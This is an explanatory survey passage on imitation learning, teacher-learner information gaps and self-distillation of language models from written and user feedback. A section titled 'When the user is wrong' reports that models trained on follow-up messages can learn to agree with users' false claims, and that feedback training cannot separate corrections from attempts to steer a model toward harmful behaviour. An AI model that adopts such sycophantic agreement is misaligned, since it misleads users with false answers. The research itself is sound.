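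Later work has found more cases where the learner's errors still grow with the length of the sequence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this happens when the model cannot represent the teacher. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially, even when teacher and learner are both simple. If the system being controlled is unstable, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can rule this out in general, but demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations do avoid it.

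The comparison also depends on how we measure the teacher's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled situations, and proves that by this measure, questioning the teacher can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

### Corrections from people on real robots

DAgger's original procedure is awkward and sometimes dangerous on a real robot, because the learner keeps control while the person only records what it should have done. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over when the robot struggles. But someone then has to watch each robot constantly, and *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that abrupt takeovers put the robot in situations its own policy would not have produced. The training data then no longer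 matches what the learner encounters on its own, which is the problem DAgger was meant to solve.

Two recent systems make the interventions smaller. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a person applies gentle corrections while the robot's policy keeps running. A second policy learns these adjustments and adds them to the first policy's output. The other system, which is force-aware, also learns an adjustment, but it calls for a person only when the contact forces it measures differ from those it predicted, so one person can supervise several robots.

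People's corrections can also improve old data. The method in *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) takes recordings of the robot acting on its own and relabels them with actions from later policies, which have learned from more human corrections. It needs no reward. Because a model produces the new labels, they could presumably repeat mistakes that no person has corrected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that adding corrections helps only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

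### The hidden prize

More demonstrations and more labels both fail when the teacher acts on something the learner cannot see. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. Suppose there are four. The first has a combination lock and hides a prize of 1. Its code never changes, so a learner could find it by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One hides a prize of 2, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The prize of 2 moves at random among the unlocked doors between attempts.

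The teacher knows where the prize is and collects 2 every time. To the learner, the three unlocked doors look the same, and each was the right one in a third of the demonstrations. The learner can best copy the teacher by opening each with probability 1/3, which earns (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67 on average. Always opening the locked door would earn 1, but the teacher never demonstrates this. DAgger doesn't help, because the same teacher supplies the labels.

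Weihs and colleagues call this shortfall the *imitation gap*. They prove that a perfect imitator learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look identical to the learner. The same can happen in self-distillation.

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives a formula for the highest rate at which a learner can agree with such a teacher. This limit is the probability of the teacher's most common action given what the learner observes, averaged over everything the learner might observe. In the door example, the limit is 1/3, however many demonstrations there are. Agreement is a poor goal here anyway, since a learner that always opens the locked door earns the most but never agrees with the teacher.

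Sometimes the learner could find the missing information by looking for it. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze called Tiger Door, in which a prize and a trap swap places at random. The learner cannot see which is which until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. The teacher can see both, so it walks straight to the prize. A learner that copies it walks to the final fork and guesses, and reaches the prize half the time. The learner would reach the prize every time if it touched the button first, but the teacher doesn't need the button and so never shows the learner how to use it. Similarly, a doctor who already has a patient's blood results won't order the test, so a triage model trained on that doctor's decisions would not learn to order it.

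### Choosing between the teacher and the reward

If the learner also receives a reward, it can use the reward where imitation fails. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, decides this separately for each situation. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures the KL divergence between the teacher's policy and this copy. The weight on imitation is

w = e^(−α × KL)

and the reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The designer chooses α, say 4. When the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.95, the divergence is 0.05 and imitation gets a weight of 0.81. At the three unlocked doors the probability is only 1/3, the divergence is 1.1, and the weight drops to 0.01. There the learner relies almost entirely on reward.

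The experiments with ADVISOR all used programs as teachers. In the doors experiment, ADVISOR earned 1, the best possible result. Pure imitation earned −0.59, learning from reward alone earned 0, and ordinary combinations of the two earned −0.17. In simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a given location 88% of the time, against 79% for reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. When the task was to find a type of object, it learned faster than reward alone but finished slightly behind, at 30% against 32%.

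Shenfeld and colleagues found that ADVISOR did no better than plain imitation in Tiger Door. On the way to the fork, the auxiliary policy can predict every step the teacher takes, so ADVISOR keeps imitating. The imitation fails only at the fork, and by then the learner has passed the turn toward the button.

Their own method uses one weight for all situations and adjusts it according to results. It trains a main policy on both the reward and agreement with the teacher, and a second policy on the reward alone. The weight on the teacher is α/(1 + λ), where λ falls when the main policy gets more reward than the second and rises when it gets less. For example, if α and λ are both 1, the weight is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, if the main policy gets 1 more unit of reward than the second, λ falls to 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.67. If it gets 1 unit less, λ rises to 1.5 and the weight falls to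 0.4.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target angle by touch alone. The teacher, a trained network that received the pen's exact position, succeeded 78% of the time. The learner succeeded 54% of the time with imitation, 47% with reward alone, and 73% with the adjustable combination. They also tried turning the teacher's guidance into a potential-based bonus, but that method learned more slowly and did not work consistently across tasks. The adjustable weight also has a weakness, because the policy trained on reward alone is not a useful standard for judging the teacher's help if that policy learns nothing.

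### Training teachers that a learner can copy

When the teacher is a trained network, designers can change the teacher instead. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train both together and penalize the teacher's reward when it acts in ways the learner cannot match. In one maze, only the teacher could tell a safe path from lava. It took the path when trained without the penalty, leaving the learner unable to follow, but walked around the whole area when trained with it. A simulated drone trained this way learned to point its camera forward, which helped the learner detect obstacles.

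The penalty forces a trade-off between doing the task well and being easy to copy. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and restricts what the teacher's policy receives. Two networks, one for the teacher's view of the scene and one for the learner's, produce short numerical summaries. Training makes summaries of the same moment more alike and summaries of different moments less alike. Details that only the teacher can see don't help with this matching, so the summaries tend to omit them. The teacher learns to act on its summaries alone, and the learner later runs the same policy on its own summaries.

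The table gives the learner's success rate in three simulated tasks. In Corners, only the teacher is told which corner to reach. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the learner sees only those ahead. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | 37% | 74% | 49% |
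| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward alone, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the teacher's observations, all the older methods came close to the teacher, so the missing information seems to explain the failures. In Corners, a network that predicted the target corner from the summaries was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. But when they let the reward alter the summaries, the hidden information returned to them and the learner's success fell to 28%.

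In two of the three tasks, a learner with no teacher did as well as RAIL, so the teacher added nothing to final performance in those tasks. Nobody can retrain a human teacher this way, but a designer could show the person only what the learner's camera sees.

### Passing the teacher

Cloning gives a learner no way to find better actions than its teacher's unless the learner already knows more than the teacher. A reward does provide a way, so learners usually imitate first and then continue with reinforcement learning, but a poor starting policy can be hard to correct. In the doors task, a learner that has imitated the teacher must first unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors, then find the whole code by chance.

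Shenfeld and colleagues' adjustable weight lets a learner imitate a teacher and learn from reward at the same time. With a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time, their learner reached 100% success in Tiger Door and 65% in a lava crossing where learning from reward alone had achieved nothing.

Another approach directly estimates how much departing from the teacher would change the final score. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015), the learner starts the task itself and stops at some point. From there it tries each available action in turn, completes the run each time, and compares the final scores. It then trains on these scores instead of the teacher's choices.

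The result depends on who completes the run. In Tiger Door, the teacher reaches the prize whether or not anyone has touched the button, so when the teacher completes the run, touching the button looks like a waste of steps. When the run is completed by a learner that already knows how to walk to a prize it can see, success is 50% without the button and 100% with it. Chang and colleagues choose between teacher and learner at random for each run. With equal chances, average success is 75% without the button and 100% with it, so touching the button looks worthwhile.

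They tested this on parsing, where the learner works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. The teachers were programs. With the best teacher, which used the correct answers, accuracy was 90.7% when the teacher completed every run and 90.5% with the random mixture. With a teacher that made arbitrary moves, the figures were 75.8% and 89.4%. The gap with a perfect teacher was larger in labelling parts of speech, where the mixture was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than relying on the teacher alone.

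Chang and colleagues prove that, if the training at each step goes well, the learner either does about as well as the teacher and could gain little by changing any single decision, or does substantially better than the teacher. With a poor teacher, however, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve may grow exponentially with the length of the task.

The method also has to return to the same point and try something else. A hospital can't do this, because once it has admitted a patient, it can't go back and see what would have happened if it had sent the same patient home. It is easy with text, and *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the idea to language models, using the teacher's completions for a set number of rounds and then the learner's.

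## How do language models learn from written feedback?

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is the answer's mark minus the group's average. If one answer in four is right, each of its tokens gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each token in the other three gets −0.25. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

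A single mark doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. If one of four answers is correct, each wrong answer gets −0.25 on every token, whether it is a program with one slip in its last line or a page of nonsense. If all four are wrong, each mark equals the average and every credit is 0, so the model learns nothing from the questions it finds hardest. A written comment can supply the missing detail. Websites for practising programming, for example, report which line divided by zero and which input caused it.

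### Following advice first, then acting alone

A learner can use a comment only if it can connect the words to actions. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021) trained this as a separate skill. Their learners, which moved through simulated mazes and rooms, could not interpret any advice at first.

In the first stage, the learner earns a reward for following advice, such as heading west, which is much easier than solving a maze. In the second, a coach advises it through a new task. The coached runs then serve as demonstrations, and a second policy learns by behavioural cloning to take the same actions without the advice. In the last stage, that policy acts alone. Simple advice can also help teach more abstract advice. Once a learner can follow compass directions, a coach can use them to steer it to a distant waypoint, and the learner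 can connect the waypoint instruction with the route it took.

In a small maze, learners coached with waypoints succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 87% for learners that copied demonstrations and 27% for learners that had only a reward. In the largest maze, the success rates were 45%, 28% and 8%. Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit of supervision. The best form of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations, even including the first stage.

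The coaches in these tests were programs. The count also favours advice, because a click on a distant waypoint counts as one unit, the same as a single press of an arrow key. In a small trial, Berkeley researchers did the coaching themselves. On tasks such as opening doors and moving objects, half an hour of their coaching produced slightly less successful policies on average than half an hour of demonstrations, with three runs of each.

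### Re-scoring an answer with the feedback in view

A language model can usually skip the first stage, because it can already act on a correction in its prompt. But the correction has no effect once it is removed from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to make the effect last.

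In one SDPO example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer uses `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO adds this feedback to the prompt and runs the same model over the old answer, without generating a new one. At each token, it records how probable that token and its main alternatives are given the feedback. The model with the feedback in its prompt is the *self-teacher*, and the model without it is the learner.

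Training reduces the gap between them, added up over the whole answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence takes the learner's probabilities first and the self-teacher's second. Each update holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore the feedback.

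Suppose that after `range(1, n` the learner assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket, while the self-teacher assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The log-ratios are ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5 for the plus sign and ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1 for the bracket. These replace GRPO's credits, so training makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely. This position adds 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.1 ≈ 1.1 to the loss. One update with a step size of 1 lowers the learner's probability for the plus sign from 0.9 to about 0.83. At the word `return`, the learner and self-teacher assign the same probability, so the log-ratio is zero and nothing changes.

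The extra computing time is small, since scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating one. SDPO compares only about the 100 most probable tokens at each position and uses a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, which made training more stable.

### What SDPO gained on coding problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The self-teacher received error messages and failed tests from the program that ran the code, or a successful solution from another attempt at the same problem if there was one. No person wrote any of this feedback. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

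These figures do not measure performance on new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) that the same 131 problems were used for both training and evaluation, although the evaluation added hidden tests. The size of SDPO's lead over GRPO is also uncertain. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) and got 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO.

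Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses feedback and gives each token its own credit. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log-ratios over each answer, so that all its tokens shared the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method, so both changes seem to help. Correcting the learner's own answers also helped, as it does in DAgger. When the learner instead copied successful answers written by the self-teacher, it reached only 42.7%.

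SDPO's benefit depended on model size. It was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and worse on an older model, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). Small models are presumably worse at working out what feedback implies for each token. Mixing the two kinds of credit helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

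### Can a model correct its own errors?

A test on nine very hard problems suggests that the self-teacher can help the learner, even though the two are the same model and should have the same misconceptions. For each problem, the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution even once in 64 attempts. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time and found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt.

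On most of the hard problems in these tests, the self-teacher could not write a correct answer at the start, even with feedback on a failed attempt. But it could still make the fault named in an error message somewhat less likely, and the next attempt would produce a new message. The self-teacher cannot correct a misunderstanding that no test reveals, because it depends on the program to detect the fault.

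*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research showing that finding an error in a chain of reasoning can require explicit reasoning. SDPO's self-teacher writes no reasoning before it scores the answer. This matters little when the feedback identifies the faulty line, but it could matter a lot when the feedback indicates only that the final number is wrong.

Errors can also build up when the teacher changes along with the learner. On the coding problems, SDPO's best score was 36.1% when the self-teacher always used the learner's latest parameters, and training eventually broke down. The best score was 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with one that followed the learner slowly.

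### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot users constantly write feedback without being asked. They say that code crashed, repeat an instruction or ask for a different tone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to these follow-up messages. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." Given that message, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, and training lowers their probability in later conversations.

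The messages came from about 14,000 real conversations, which yielded around 50,000 examples of an answer followed by a user's reaction. Other researchers had already filtered these conversations for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, keeping roughly 3% of a larger set of chats. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the learner was re-scoring text it had not written. The training signal is therefore approximate, because the learner gets corrections for other models' mistakes.

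The table gives scores before and after training. The last column uses a random sample of conversations instead of the filtered collection.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
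| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

With filtered conversations, the only clear decline was in the smaller model's maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly made small gains. Copying the logged answers cannot explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it to imitate those answers directly.

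Follow-ups unrelated to the answer did little harm. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the log-ratios stayed close to zero, but a request to make the email more formal strongly lowered the probability of words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models to suit individual users, who were simulated by other models. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the judge model chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the trained model soon reversed its behaviour.

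### Does the method maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial justification for learning from follow-ups. Suppose each user has a hidden reward for every possible exchange. They assume that the probability of a follow-up o is proportional to its usual probability times e^r(x,y,o), so users tend to write whatever serves them best. They also assume that the model with the follow-up in view applies Bayes' rule, treating the message as evidence about which answer came before it. Averaged over the user's possible replies, the log-ratio for a whole answer is then

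r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the expected hidden reward of the answer and Z makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. Increasing the log-ratio therefore appears to increase the hidden reward.

They call these assumptions idealised. Because Z also depends on the answer, a larger log-ratio need not mean a larger reward. Bayes' rule can also favour worse answers. Suppose a good answer and a bad one are equally probable, and users complain about 20% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. A complaint then raises the probability that the answer was bad from 50% to 80%, so a learner that followed Bayes' rule would move towards bad answers. In practice, the prompt tells the model to use the later message to guide its answer, and the model usually treats a complaint as a reason to answer differently. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation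 is.

### When the user is wrong

Even a model that interprets follow-ups correctly may learn something false. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model gives in, SDPO will make "Sydney" more probable in later conversations too. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, reviews evidence that models trained to follow instructions tend to adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. It adds that challenging a model without offering a new answer can make it abandon a right answer but does not get it to correct a wrong one. If training preserves that pattern, messages like "Are you sure?" could do more harm than good.

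Filtering out false messages might not stop a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues in which a model learned from conversations where users gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Every answer in the training examples was correct, but the model also learned to confirm users' wrong answers.

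Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets follow-ups. Another safeguard is to check the result and update the model only if the feedback led to a better answer.

### Learning from a corrected second attempt

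Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used this safeguard in a two-turn exchange where the model answers a question, receives a written critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improves the second answer but does little for the first, because the model learns to rely on a critique that it won't have later.

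Song and colleagues therefore trained the model to give the second answer in response to the original question alone. They weighted each second answer by its mark minus the average mark of the *first* answers. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right and critiques make all the second ones right. Subtracting the second answers' average would give each a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques when they worked best. Subtracting the first answers' average gives each a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If a misleading critique leads to a wrong second answer, its weight is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and training makes that answer less probable.

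In another version, the model also learns to predict the critique. It can then criticise its own drafts when no critic is available, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds. Both versions beat training on marks alone. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, first-answer accuracy was 37% when the model learned from marks alone, 80% when it learned to copy second answers, and 88% when it learned to predict the critiques. The gains were much smaller on MATH500, a set of maths problems, where the scores were 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%, in the same order.

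The critic was Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its comments may have contained knowledge that the learner lacked, so a critic as weak as the learner might help less. But training on second answers worked less well when the learner received only a right-or-wrong verdict on its first answer, so the written comments did matter.

### Training the teacher together with the learner

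Li, Nijkamp and colleagues saw a different weakness in SDPO. As the learner absorbs the feedback, it makes fewer simple mistakes, but nothing trains the self-teacher to detect subtler ones. Their method, variational policy distillation (VPD), therefore also trains the self-teacher.

If the self-teacher gives both a correct attempt and a wrong one twice the probability that the learner does, the feedback has not helped it tell them apart. VPD trains the self-teacher to raise the ratio of its probability to the learner's for correct attempts and lower it for wrong ones, relative to a moving average over both kinds of attempt. The learner then copies the self-teacher's token probabilities, as in SDPO. VPD worked best with one teacher update for every five learner updates, and training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

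On LiveCodeBench problems, VPD reached 49.6%, about two points more than SDPO in the same tests. On science questions, where successful attempts served as feedback, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2% with VPD, 74.4% with SDPO and 73.1% with GRPO. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, at 66.3% against 69.8%, but reached 74.3% with VPD. This suggests training can make up for some of a small model's difficulty in using feedback. VPD also beat SDPO when the model wrote critiques of its own failed attempts.

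Li, Li and colleagues' *MulFeRL* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The learner receives verbal feedback only when every attempt at a question has failed, since GRPO can already learn from a mixture of successes and failures. If new attempts with the feedback also fail, the model does not change. On eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks, the method averaged 46.3%, against 39.6% for GRPO and 38.8% for SDPO. The feedback came from a model that could stand in for a user.

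The methods differ in who supplied the words and in what stops bad feedback from changing the learner.

| Method | Source of the feedback | What the learner trains towards | Protection against bad feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO on coding problems | Program output and the model's own correct answers | The self-teacher's token probabilities | None beyond the accuracy of the program |
| SDPO on user follow-ups | Real people's messages, with simulated users for personalisation | The self-teacher's token probabilities | None |
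| Two-turn training | A larger model's critiques | Second answers | Wrong second answers become less probable |
| VPD | Program output, the model's own correct answers or its own critiques | A trained self-teacher's token probabilities | The self-teacher also trains on marks |
| MulFeRL | A model standing in for a user | Answers that a checker accepts | No change unless some answers improve |

The only method that learned from ordinary people's words does not check whether those words are right, partly because a program can check a maths answer or run code but has no reference answer for most conversations.

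### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

The self-teacher's extra information can also harm the learner. Kim and colleagues gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 maths problems that it solved only some of the time. Without a solution in its prompt, it scored 30% and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including about 180 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". With a full correct solution in its prompt, it scored 98% in under 1,900 tokens and used about nine such words.

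In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of a model on 800 correct answers written alone and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second only 20.2%. Since all the training answers were correct, mistakes in them cannot explain the drop. A model that has the solution doesn't need to question its steps or try another route, and the copy trained on its answers learns this confident style without having the solution.

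SDPO caused similar damage. When the self-teacher saw full solutions, the model's performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that often express uncertainty. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. Losing expressions of doubt therefore seems to explain part of the damage, but perhaps not all of it.

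*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) offers further evidence, with an explanation that resembles the hidden prize problem. Each self-teacher sees the solution to one problem, so a learner without those solutions can match only an average of the self-teachers.

The same confident style improved scores on the chemistry questions that Hübotter and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. The chemistry questions fall into six main types, so a model can learn a short procedure for each and has less need to explore. They tested this explanation by varying the number of maths problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, a model trained with SDPO quickly mastered the training set, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, it did worse than a model trained with GRPO, even on the training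 problems. On maths tests outside the training set, SDPO left the model worse than before training, even with the full set of about 14,000 problems.

Training the self-teacher reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When Li and colleagues trained VPD on maths, performance collapsed later than with SDPO, but GRPO still did best. The same happened with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Robert and Qader describe collapse as a narrowing of the range of reasoning paths a model can produce. They identify three ways to control it: adjusting which tokens count most, what information the teacher receives, and when its guidance changes or fades.

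Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution shown to the self-teacher, leaving only the final write-up. The model's score then fell by less, but it still ended up below the original. A user's short comment contains even less information than a write-up, so it may do less damage to reasoning. However, Kim and colleagues did not test comments, and the smaller model that learned from users' messages did lose some of its ability in maths and coding.

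## What do explanations add to answers and examples?

The right answer to a case doesn't show which features of the case made it right. Suppose every pneumonia patient in a hospital's records either had low blood pressure and came by ambulance, or had normal blood pressure and came on foot. Many in the first group died and most in the second recovered. A learner can predict survival from blood pressure, arrival by ambulance, or both, and each rule fits the records equally well. But when a patient with normal blood pressure arrives by ambulance because she lives alone, the rules give different predictions.

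As with the asthma pattern, more records of the same kind would not help. A doctor can settle the question by saying that the patients died because their blood pressure was low. A contrasting patient would settle it too, but somebody has to find one, and more features require more such patients. If ten features always agree and each contrasting patient rules out about half of those remaining, it takes up to four patients to identify the feature that the doctor could name in one sentence.

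### Marking features that should not count

The learner still has to turn that sentence into different predictions. Suppose a model starts from a score of −2, adds a weight for each feature the patient has, and converts the total into a probability of death. To predict 88% for patients with both features and 12% for patients with neither, the two weights must add up to 4, but the records don't determine how to split that total. Ordinary training favours small weights, so it gives each feature a weight of 2, and the woman who lives alone gets −2 + 2 = 0, or a 50% risk. If training also penalises the ambulance weight, that weight moves towards 0 and the other towards 4. The model fits the records as well as before, but her predicted risk falls towards 12%.

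Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, extended this idea to neural networks, which have no single weight for each feature. They penalised the network according to how much its output changed when an input annotated as irrelevant changed slightly. The penalty is soft, so a feature that someone marked as irrelevant by mistake can still have some influence.

One of their tests used small images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and three pixels in the top row all differed, while in the other neither was true. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took annotations on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

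Another test used pictures of handwritten digits with an added grey square. The square's shade revealed the digit during training but was random during testing. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits.

The strength of the penalty is hard to choose because the held-out data usually used to compare settings contain the same misleading pattern. The researchers recommend raising the penalty until it is about as large as the ordinary training loss. An explanation can also point to a rule that is harder to learn. With few training images, marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images instead of nearly 10,000.

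The researchers did the annotating in these tests themselves, and they had planted the misleading features. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, they trained a series of networks, penalising each new one for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the altered digits, the second network recovered normal accuracy.

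### Turning a reason into labels

People usually give reasons in words rather than by marking inputs. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) converted such reasons into small programs that could label new data. In one task, a person read a news sentence with two highlighted names, decided whether the two people were married, and explained why. The person might note, for example, that "her husband" appeared within three words of the second name.

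A parser with about 200 hand-written templates produced several possible programs from each explanation. The system discarded any program that gave the wrong label to the sentence being explained, labelled every sentence the same way, or duplicated another program. These checks removed over 95% of the incorrect programs. The remaining programs labelled thousands of sentences, and the system estimated each program's reliability from how often it disagreed with the others. The system then trained a classifier on the combined labels.

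Giving 30 explanations took people about as long as giving 60 labels. The table compares the resulting classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses true cases or reports false ones.

| Task | Source of the explanations | 60 labels | 30 explanations | Largest set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in the news | Graduate students | 15.9 | 50.1 | 55.0 (10,000 labels) |
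| Chemicals that cause diseases | A person who put published rules into words | 32.6 | 42.3 | 44.5 (3,000 labels) |
| Proteins affected by enzymes | Specialists in the field | 42.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 (1,000 labels) |

With enough labels, ordinary training outperformed training on explanations, because the programs parsed from the explanations made mistakes. A perfect parser raised the average score only from 46.6 to 46.8. The rules people stated could often be improved, and when Hancock and colleagues changed one element of a correctly parsed program, they found a more accurate program 57% of the time. For example, one person's rule checked for "husband" just before the first name and was 13.6% accurate, but the same rule applied to the second name was 66.2% accurate.

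This method can separate two rules only if the unlabelled data include cases where they disagree. In the hospital example, a program that checks blood pressure would label the woman who lives alone as low-risk, and the classifier could learn from her record. If the unlabelled records were all like the original ones, the ambulance rule would remain as plausible as before. Later work mostly kept the method and improved the conversion of explanations into programs. *Teach me how to Label* (2021), for example, uses a language model to write the programs, and argues that a more accurate parser would let people explain themselves more loosely.

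### Predicting the explanation

A learner can also learn from an explanation by predicting it. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) placed learners in simulated rooms with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. After each choice, a program produced a sentence naming the features that made the choice right or wrong, which the learner also had to predict. Both the choice and the prediction drew on the same internal representation, so learning to predict the sentence changed the information available for choosing. The learner needed explanations only during training.

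In ordinary versions of the task, learners trained with explanations succeeded more than 90% of the time. In three-dimensional rooms, learners without explanations did little better than chance. The researchers then changed the training so that the odd object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture together. In the test, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. Learners without explanations mostly chose by colour. Learners whose explanations had mentioned only one of the three features chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although using any of them had earned the same reward in training.

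Explanations also helped learners find the relevant feature by experiment. In another task, only one feature determined the reward in each episode, and the learner had three trials to discover which. In these trials it could use a wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object and see whether it earned a reward. A fourth trial tested what the learner had found, for ten times the reward. Learners trained with explanations learned to run these experiments, unlike those trained on rewards alone.

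Sentences about the learner's own behaviour helped most, and sentences taken from unrelated rooms did not help. The learners began with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions, whereas a person can learn from hearing a reason once.

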